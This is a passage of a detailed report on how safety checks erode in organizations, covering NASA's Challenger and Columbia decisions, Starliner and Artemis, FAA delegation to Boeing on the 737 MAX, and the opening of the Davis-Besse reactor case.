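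The models are also hard to refute. In Snook's account, the applied stage can last for years until a random event ends it, so a long period without an accident fits the theory as well as a disaster does. Rasmussen argues that if an extra precaution had prevented a particular accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it later, but nobody can test this. *Going Solid*, which applies his model to patient safety, calls the model "descriptive rather than normative", meaning that it describes how organizations behave without prescribing how they should.

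The direction of movement is easier to test. If cost pressure weakens checks, organizations under more pressure should check less strictly, and New York's garages did pass more cars when rivals were close by. That finding supports the role of pressure in Rasmussen's model but provides little evidence of gradual movement over time. A full test would require recording what many organizations actually do each year, before any accident, and then seeing which ones fail. Forecasting when a particular organization will fail would also require knowing how far it is from the boundary and how fast it is moving.

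A further objection is that departures from rules are often improvements. A valve factory that cuts its test from 60 minutes to 42 loses almost no protection, and the helicopters' radio practice had a reasonable purpose. The size of the gap between rule and practice is therefore a poor measure of danger, and someone who treats every gap as drift would forbid useful changes along with dangerous ones. A school of safety research known as the "New View" goes further and treats people's ability to adapt as a main source of safety. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper critical of the school, argues that no published, peer-reviewed empirical study shows whether any of its propositions are valid.

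### Measuring the distance

A construction company can judge its safety by counting injuries, because they are frequent. For nuclear plants and similar hazards, Rasmussen notes, engineers have to predict the risk from a model of how accidents unfold, and staff can then check how often each defence fails in operation. Suppose a plant has three independent defences that each fail one time in 100, so that all three fail together one time in a million. If budget cuts raise each failure rate to one in 20, all three fail together one time in 8,000. That is 125 times as often, although a manager responsible for one defence sees only a fivefold increase. Regular tests of each defence would reveal the change years before an accident did, but those tests are verification practices that someone has to pay for.

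Researchers have also tried to model drift as a whole. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) simulated safety culture in NASA's human spaceflight programme. Such a simulation can show how pressures and safety efforts might interact over time, but the accuracy of its forecasts depends on its assumptions about how strongly each affects the other.

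Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, directly measured movement toward a limit. When one program's request to another fails, it often sends the request again. A retry can succeed but adds load, so engineers limit the share of attempts that may be retries. Krasnovsky tracked that share in eight test runs with planted faults and calculated how far the software was from its limits if it kept moving in the same direction. In two runs, retries made up 16.7 per cent of attempts to read a catalogue, against a limit of 50 per cent. The share had been falling in one run and rising in the other, which the current figure alone would not show.

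The method also distinguishes a change in the work from a change in the rule. When Krasnovsky lowered the limits from 50 to 20 per cent for the run with the rising share, the calculated distance to the nearest limit fell from 1.39 to 0.19, although the software's behaviour had not changed. The method also tracked components that engineers had split, merged or replaced. A version that ignored those changes could make only 129 of the 362 assessments and got 48 verdicts on the limits wrong, while the version that tracked them made 304 and got them all right.

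These were small trials with artificial faults. The limits were administrative, and Krasnovsky has not yet tied them to actual service failures. Nobody has tested whether the projected path forecasts anything. The measurements also leave out pressure on the organization. Engineers could use them to see that retries are approaching the limit, but not that their managers keep allowing more retries because of a launch date.

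## Redefining warning signs as acceptable: NASA's O-rings and foam

People in Rasmussen's model cannot see the safety boundary they are approaching. NASA had more information, because its engineers took the space shuttle's booster rockets apart after almost every flight and measured the damage. The engineers reported their findings in formal reviews, where NASA kept approving the next launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard.

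Suppose the design at the imaginary valve factory allows no leaks, and one valve leaks a drop an hour. Engineers calculate that a pipeline could tolerate ten drops an hour, so they ship the valve. When a later valve leaks four drops, they compare it with ten rather than zero, and they come to see four as normal. Each decision is based on a calculation, and the factory ends up selling leaky valves without anyone having decided to.

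Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why such signs looked harmless at the time. Every shuttle mission returned with problems, so one more did not stand out. After engineers fixed a problem that had caused damage, the next flight often showed little or no damage, which convinced them that the fix had worked. They attributed some incidents to unusual circumstances that they did not expect to recur. When a kind of damage became frequent, they took this to mean that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

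### The O-rings, flight by flight

Workers at the launch site stacked each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed every joint between segments, called a field joint, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The second ring was a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

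Thiokol's analysis predicted that pressure would close the joint, but in a 1977 test the joint opened slightly. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol kept it. In December 1982 Marshall stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, because the second O-ring might lose contact as the joint opened. NASA's rules required such systems to survive one failure, so officials signed a waiver for the joint in March 1983, a week before the next flight.

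| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Headquarters' review of the next flight did not cover it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Approved the next flight, accepting some erosion |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints and two nozzle joints, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Called it an acceptable risk |
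| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup had eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |
| October 1985 | Gas had passed rings in two field joints | Headquarters' review of the next flight did not cover it |

The 1984 approval relied on Thiokol's calculation that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and on a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed, a margin of under 6 per cent. The ring from April 1985 had lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, explained that the limit applied only to rings that sealed, and that this one never had, because putty had hidden a defect during a leak test. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told him that the failure should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the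 field joints.

Marshall responded by running the leak test at higher pressure. Technicians tested a joint by pumping air between its rings. Higher pressure was more likely to expose a bad ring, but it also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas then jetted through them. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12 per cent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 per cent at 100 and 88 per cent at 200. The test was causing much of the damage that reviewers then had to excuse, but NASA and Thiokol, who knew that pressure and damage were linked, kept the higher pressure to be sure each ring could seal.

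A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until engineers resolved the problem or showed that it would not recur. Mulloy waived this one six times in a row. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report constraints to the shuttle programme office at the Johnson centre, but managers there and at headquarters did not know about this one. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could destroy a shuttle. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, though engineers were still looking for a fix. The Thiokol manager who drafted the request later explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before *Challenger* flew. Mulloy called the entry an error.

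Each safe return also seemed to count in the boosters' favour. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) recounts his finding that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Even if the engineers were right, the shuttle had a 79 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, so the clean record before *Challenger* gave little reason to favour one estimate over the other.

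### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, after the Challenger launch had been postponed several times, forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In their bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact, a ring at 75°F lost it for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained it when they ended the test after ten minutes.

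In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol asked for a break to confer in private. Its managers then overruled the engineers and recommended a launch. An ordinary review required the contractor to certify that its hardware was ready to fly, but Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, later testified that the company had found itself trying, without success, to prove that the booster would fail.

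Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects, told the Commission that he chose not to pass the concerns to Johnson, although his deputy had advised him to. Nobody invited a safety representative to the call. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

Those on the call had considered only the seven flights with damaged field joints, which ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. One of those 20 had lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the other 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

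That overstates the case somewhat, because all four cold flights took place after Marshall raised the leak-test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds. At that pressure, damage appeared on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warmer ones, a split that would happen by chance about once in 90 times. Anyone on the call could have made this comparison with figures NASA and Thiokol already had.

The data did not show at what temperature the rings became unsafe. No shuttle had flown with its rings below 53°F, and the Commission estimated that *Challenger*'s were at 31°F. Three test motors fired on the ground at 40 to 49°F had shown no damage, but they lay on their sides, unlike a booster in flight. The engineers' limit of 53°F came from past flights, not from a calculation, and nobody could show whether the joint would work at 31°F.

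### Foam as a maintenance problem

Insulating foam had been falling from the shuttle's fuel tank since the early flights, although the design required the tank to shed no debris. Shuttles came home with damaged heat tiles, which technicians replaced. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how NASA came to treat foam loss as a "turnaround" problem, meaning repair work between flights, rather than a danger to the flight.

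In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke away and hit a booster. Managers asked for a study of the cause and flew two more missions before it was finished. On the second, in January 2003, foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing 81.7 seconds after launch.

Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. CAIB counted three requests, none of which produced an image. Managers asked whether there was a firm requirement for pictures, which the engineers could not establish without seeing the damage. The chair of the mission management team stopped an inquiry that had already reached the Defense Department, partly because it had not come through official channels. As at Thiokol, the engineers had to prove danger before anyone would act. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

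NASA was also trying to launch Node 2, a module of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. According to a statement published by SpaceRef, staff even received a computer screen saver about the goal. If managers had classed the October foam loss as a threat to safety, they would have had to resolve it before flying again, which would have put the date at risk. CAIB found no order to put Node 2 ahead of safety, but it thought the schedule might have begun to influence such decisions.

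### What happened to the reforms after *Challenger*

NASA had changed a good deal after 1986. It recorded anomalies so that staff could follow trends, opened every level of the readiness reviews to engineers and gave astronauts a say in the final decision to launch. It also moved control of the shuttle programme from Johnson Space Center to headquarters, so that problems would be reported higher up the organisation.

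The Commission had also recommended a safety office with its own money and direct authority over all NASA safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority. Safety staff at each centre still reported to the centre's director, and their funds came from the activities they were supposed to check. Vaughan notes that they could not run independent tests to challenge a project's conclusions. In 1996 NASA moved control of the programme back to Johnson.

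Vaughan says ordinary forgetting may have played a part, but she puts more weight on the White House and Congress. They set the budgets, and NASA's leaders responded by cutting safety staff and shifting oversight to contractors. The Commission had criticized NASA for its schedule without asking who had made it so tight. CAIB examined that question and contrasted NASA with the US Navy's submarine programmes.

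### Did managers know what they were doing?

*Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall centre, reports the Rogers Commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but neither told senior officials nor acted in time. Vaughan began with a similar suspicion, telling Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives she instead found people who consistently followed NASA's procedures, and she concluded that the Commission had misunderstood their language. At NASA, for example, a waiver was a documented step that officials had to sign, although the word sounds like a decision to ignore a rule.

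Her account explains how the problem could persist for four years while it was openly known. Thiokol's engineers helped write the analyses that called the damage acceptable. In August 1985 headquarters received a detailed history of the damage and advice that it was safe to keep flying. Even Boisjoly told the Commission he had been comfortable with flights inside the range of past experience. NASA also grounded shuttles for faults it considered clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, which managers who cared only about the schedule would be unlikely to have done.

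Conformity explains the last year before the *Challenger* accident less well, because managers had the information in front of them. Marshall broke a reporting rule by keeping the launch constraint to itself. Before a 1985 flight, an 18-page analysis that discussed the cold was cut to a single chart for headquarters that didn't mention temperature. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who had plainly told them their fears. Managers also had the information during *Columbia*'s flight, when the one who stopped the inquiry about pictures wrote in an email that the case for flying after the October foam loss had been "lousy".

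CAIB largely adopted Vaughan's view, but that is not independent support, because she worked on its staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), wrote most of the chapter that sets out the argument. The events after *Challenger* are better evidence. The managers responsible for the decision were transferred or retired early, and 17 years later other managers made a similar mistake. If the wrong people had been the whole problem, replacing them should have helped more.

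Jones, a NASA engineer, blames the design. Officials stopped calculating risk during the Apollo moon programme because they feared how the public would react to the numbers. Shuttle designers then put a fragile spacecraft beside its fuel tanks, with no escape system. This explanation shows why the errors were so deadly, but not why people kept accepting the damage.

### Starliner and Artemis

Boeing built its Starliner capsule under a fixed-price contract to carry astronauts to the space station. Ten thrusters failed on its first uncrewed test flight in 2019 and three on the second in 2022, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wrote that investigators of those flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the first crewed flight, in June 2024, "without resolving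 the core thermal qualification issues", according to its own investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could not move forward until controllers recovered some of them.

For 41 months of the five years before that flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. NASA wanted a second supplier besides SpaceX, and witnesses described a belief that managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

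The outcome was different this time because NASA brought the capsule home empty. Another thruster failed on the way down, and if the one remaining backup had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. In February 2026 Isaacman classified the flight as NASA's most serious type of mishap, although SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes that he did not mean to equate it with the shuttle losses.

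The heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule is harder to judge. After an uncrewed trip around the Moon in 2022, inspectors found more than 100 places where charred material had broken off, some more than an inch deep. NASA decided to fly four astronauts on the next mission, Artemis II, without replacing the shield. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, wrote in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that NASA was using the same flawed thinking that had caused both shuttle accidents. Another critic, quoted by Scientific American, put the risk of failure between one in five and one in 50.

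But NASA had looked for a cause and tested its explanation on the ground. Engineers concluded that the Artemis heat shield was not porous enough, so gas built up inside it and cracked the surface. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* explains that a steeper descent would avoid the heating that caused this. Two members of an independent review team first opposed the plan, but the team later endorsed NASA's conclusions unanimously. NASA still expected some material to break off, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*.

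Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. Inspectors found about nine damaged places, according to a news report reposted in *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74*, and NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had performed as the ground tests suggested. The safe landing is weak evidence, since most such flights would succeed even with a one-in-five chance of failure. The small amount of damage is stronger evidence, because NASA had committed to an explanation before the flight, and damage as bad as the first shield's would have shown that the explanation was wrong.

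## Handing the check to the company being checked: the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA's reviewers knew about the damaged O-rings and the falling foam when they approved the next flight. By contrast, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know some of the most important facts about the Boeing 737 MAX when the agency approved the airliner in 2017. The FAA had assigned most of the checking to Boeing employees, a practice called *delegation*. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard.

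### What the FAA delegates, and why

An airliner needs two kinds of approval before it carries passengers. The FAA issues a *type certificate* for a design once the maker has shown that the design meets the safety rules. An *airworthiness certificate*, issued at the end of production, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. At the valve factory, the type certificate would be approval of the drawings, and the airworthiness certificate would be a tag on each valve that passed its test. A mistake in the drawings ends up in every valve, and a technician who only compares valves with the drawings won't find it.

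Federal law lets the FAA delegate work on both certificates. The FAA has delegated work to companies in various forms since 1956, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015), which audits the Department of Transportation (DOT) and its agencies, including the FAA. The current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005 and took full effect in 2009. The FAA authorizes a company, and the company chooses employees to judge on the FAA's behalf whether its products meet the rules. During the MAX project, these employees were called "authorized representatives".

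About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's representatives in certification work. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, of whom six were senior. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Each FAA engineer oversaw roughly 60 representatives on average, in addition to doing their own certification work.

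The FAA delegates partly because it is short of staff and partly because Boeing's engineers know their own systems better than a government engineer can. It has relied on them more as aircraft have become more complex. Regulators in other countries also delegate. Congress favoured delegation as a way to make approvals more efficient. On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first MAX crash, President Trump signed a law that lets manufacturers ask the FAA to lift limits on how their representatives certify items of low and medium risk, as Insurance Journal's *Investigation Found FAA Employees Warned of Boeing Influence Over Safety Approvals* (2019) reported.

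The FAA was supposed to keep the risky and novel items for itself, but in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The figure comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

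ODA also changed whom the checkers answered to. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed its representatives, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's engineers. As a result, the FAA had far fewer questions to handle. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives under the older one knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. Boeing paid its representatives, much as factories in Gujarat paid the auditors who inspected them. The evaluators now embedded at some AI laboratories are instead paid by the outside organizations they work for.

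Unions representing FAA staff objected in February 2017, a month before the MAX won approval. They wrote that the office overseeing Boeing focused on meeting the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. They also doubted that a company with large sums at stake would always judge its own compliance correctly.

### The pressure to keep changes small

Boeing built the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's rival jet. It updated the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new plane. Under the Changed Product Rule, the redesigned parts and the areas they affected generally had to meet current safety rules, but the rest of the plane could meet older ones. Boeing also won an exception from installing a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide what to deal with first when several warnings come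 at once. It had argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of training their 737 pilots in simulators for the new model. The Columbian, reporting on the inspector general's 2020 timeline, attributes this demand to Southwest Airlines, a key early customer. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to present new features as small changes to familiar ones. In 2013 its managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to a simulator requirement.

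The programme was also under schedule pressure. Its leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and its former general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, told House investigators that one of their mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to a plane's electronics have broken anything.

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor on the fuselage showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The plane had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If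 that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight.

### How MCAS outgrew its review

Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the stabilizer further. The joint review's chair wrote that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

A manufacturer writes certification plans that explain how it will show that each part of an aircraft meets the rules. The FAA can approve a plan itself or delegate the approval. The timeline below combines findings from the House committee and the inspector general.

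| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | House investigators found no evidence that any representative who knew of the test told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, and a representative concurs | Early briefings on MCAS are short and give few details |
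| Late 2013 | | Delegates 28 of 87 plans to Boeing |
| December 2015 | A representative asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Does not hear of the question |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS, and hours later Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Agrees to the removal, unaware of the redesign |
| June 2016 | A representative questions repeated activation after a test pilot has trouble with it | Does not hear of the question |
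| November 2016 | | Has delegated 79 of 91 plans |
| March 2017 | | Has delegated all 91 plans and certifies the plane |

According to Boeing's notes from the 2013 meeting, staff chose the description because there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasized that MCAS was new. Boeing's lawyer told the House committee in 2020 that staff at the meeting had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that Boeing had kept the name only for internal use and that, according to the same notes, staff were to describe the software externally as part of Speed Trim.

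The description mattered because the FAA had to decide which plans were too risky to delegate, and it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about the risk. According to the inspector general, the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment recommended delegating MCAS without knowing that it had become more powerful. Boeing then had the authority to approve a system whose importance the FAA had misjudged. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that the plans delegated by 2016 included those for the flight controls and stabilizer, which covered MCAS.

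The FAA's test pilots learned of the change when they flew the plane in the last months before approval, but the agency's safety engineers did not. The inspector general blamed poor communication within the FAA and between the FAA and Boeing.

Boeing also decided which of its analyses the FAA would see. In one, it rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was extremely unlikely. Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document, so the FAA did not have to review it. A revised assessment in 2016 found that a false activation of MCAS would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing followed federal guidelines in assuming that pilots would react within four seconds, although its own test pilot had taken more than 10.

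Boeing's representatives had asked about both of the faults that later proved fatal, the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activation. When they asked about repeated activation, Boeing found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. No rule obliged representatives to pass a concern to the FAA once their colleagues had explained it away, so these questions stayed inside the company. The representatives had the expertise that justified delegation and used it to raise the right concerns, but nobody forced Boeing to fix the faults.

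### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty replacement sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and they landed safely. The captain listed several warnings in the log but did not mention the switches.

The next crew took off the following morning without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff with 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

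Pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed because Boeing had removed it from their manual. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing knew this in 2017 and kept delivering the aircraft, and a representative who also knew did not tell the FAA.

### What the representatives said about pressure

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX. According to The Wall Street Journal, more than 500 answered. Of these, 29 per cent were "concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure", and more than 80 per cent were confident that procedures existed to deal with concerns about excessive pressure. According to the House committee, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure.

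The 29 and 80 per cent add up to more than 100, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 9 per cent trusted that there was a procedure and still feared using it. An auditor who checked only for the procedure would have passed Boeing. The presentation of the results also acknowledged that conflict could arise when employees had to develop a technical proposal and then approve it.

Later surveys asked similar questions. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, a 2022 article from The Seattle Times, gives most of these figures:

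| Survey | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences or retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2016 | 39% | 29% |
| Boeing, 2019 | 44% | 37% |
| Commissioned by Boeing, 2022 | just under 14% | 24.1% |

Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* gives the last figure as 24.1 per cent of respondents who "expressed some concern". Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, developed the 2022 survey, which went to just over 1,000 engineers. About 71 per cent responded, so some 170 people expressed concern. Only 49 per cent of respondents thought interference had eased.

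The fall from 44 to 14 per cent is large enough to suggest a real improvement, though Boeing paid for the survey and the questions may not have been the same. Fear of retaliation fell much less. Soltes said that around 20 per cent of employees in any large multinational typically report such fear, which would make Boeing nearly normal, except that most employees elsewhere do not act for a safety regulator. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, called the result terrible. The FAA later published a review by an expert panel, based on documents, surveys and more than 250 interviews. The panel reported that representatives still questioned whether they could use Boeing's reporting systems without retaliation.

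### Did delegation cause the failure?

In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Two leading Republicans on the House committee, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, had already said the same of the FAA in a statement that AJOT published, adding that the FAA and Boeing needed to re-examine the assumptions behind the FAA's decisions. The joint review also found that the FAA had applied the Changed Product Rule properly.

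Having followed the process is a weak defence when investigators doubt the process itself. The joint review found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address how changes interact with each other and with the pilots. It also stated that complying with every regulation does not necessarily ensure safety, because regulations cannot foresee every way that complex systems interact.

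A stronger defence is the joint review's finding that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately engaged. The record gives this some support. The FAA has delegated for decades, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The FAA's own staff might also have missed the danger, since they worked with the same four-second guideline. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, including the MAX's rudder cables. In January 2019 the agency began its own detailed analysis of MCAS, which gave several of its engineers their first full picture of how the system worked. Yet the MAX kept flying until three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had grounded it. The FAA may not have finished its analysis by then, but the delay makes it hard to assume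 that better information alone would have prevented the accidents.

In a 2021 audit, the inspector general concluded that Boeing's ODA process and structure "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent". The audit also found that FAA engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with oversight.

These two positions are compatible, because the joint review's defence of delegation depends on adequate engagement by the regulator, which the MAX project lacked. The reviewers found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. They also found that Boeing's internal procedures limited direct contact between its representatives and FAA staff, and that letting a manufacturer approve its own certification plans did not appear to be widespread. Adequate engagement requires experienced government engineers to spend time on the details, and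 delegation is meant to save that time. A regulator that delegates because it is short of staff will therefore find it hard to stay adequately engaged.

There is therefore strong evidence that delegation kept important facts from the FAA. It is less certain that the FAA would have acted on them, although the House committee thought FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had fully understood MCAS.

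### The door plug and the return of authority

In 2019, after the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-flight. The jet was about two months old, so FAA inspectors had issued its certificate, and they had not caught the fault. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 a month.

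The accident also led to an audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), which judged those processes ineffective. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), the FAA had set no criteria for returning authority to Boeing, and managers who began a request to expand the functions of Boeing's ODA did not know that investigations of undue pressure were under way. The FAA accepted all 16 recommendations.

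In September 2025 the FAA returned part of the authority, and Boeing and the agency began issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) argued that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The door plug supports that argument, since a fault may be easier to see during assembly than in a finished plane. On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to issue all the certificates for both models. The FAA (2026) explained that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in its own weeks and in Boeing's. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency had by then raised the monthly production limit to 47.

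Having the FAA and Boeing inspect jets in alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare them, because both saw planes from the same production lines over the same months. If Boeing's staff had routinely passed common faults that FAA inspectors would have caught, the FAA should have found faults in a noticeably larger share of jets. For example, if each had examined 160 jets, and the FAA had found faults in 40 and Boeing in only 20, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

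The comparison is much less informative about rare faults, which are the ones that cause accidents. Suppose one jet in 100 had a dangerous hidden defect, and FAA inspectors caught every such defect while Boeing's staff caught none. If each group inspected 160 jets, there would be a 78 per cent chance that the FAA found two or fewer. Nobody could distinguish such a small difference from chance. Comparable findings could also mean that both sides miss the same defects. FAA inspectors had also missed the door plug problem. The FAA's announcement includes no counts and does not define "comparable".

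Boeing's staff also knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing the results. Their work therefore shows how they perform when watched, and the pressure to deliver may be stronger once the comparison has ended. The trial also did not test the kind of delegation that failed with MCAS. An airworthiness check compares each plane with its approved design, and the approved design of every MAX delivered before the crashes included the flawed software.

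The FAA could keep learning from the comparison by having its own inspectors repeat the final check on a small random sample of Boeing's jets, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings. In its July announcement, the FAA promises inspections, audits and monitoring of production but does not mention repeating the final check.

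## Postponing an inspection: the Davis-Besse reactor

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the regulator accepted a delay to a check it had asked for, rather than handing most of the checking to the company as happened with the 737 MAX. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to look for cracks in the reactor's lid by 31 December, then agreed to wait until 16 February 2002. When workers examined the lid, they found that acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's pressurized water.

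### How acid gets through a reactor lid

The lid, or vessel head, is an 80-ton steel cap, 18 feet across, bolted to the top of the reactor. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through it and hold the machinery that raises and lowers the control rods. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists corrosion but can crack under stress in hot water. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water that escapes through a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry, harmless crystals, but if some stays liquid, the acid becomes concentrated and dissolves carbon steel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the most detailed official account of the case, cites a 1987 industry study that put the rate at up to four inches a year.

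A crack along the length of a nozzle mostly causes leaks, but a crack around it can break the nozzle off. The pressure would then shoot the nozzle out of the lid, leaving a hole two to four inches wide. The reactor would lose cooling water, and if the emergency cooling also failed, the core would melt. In 2001 the NRC's engineers were worried about nozzles breaking off, but corrosion turned out to be the greater danger.

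### From a deadline to a compromise

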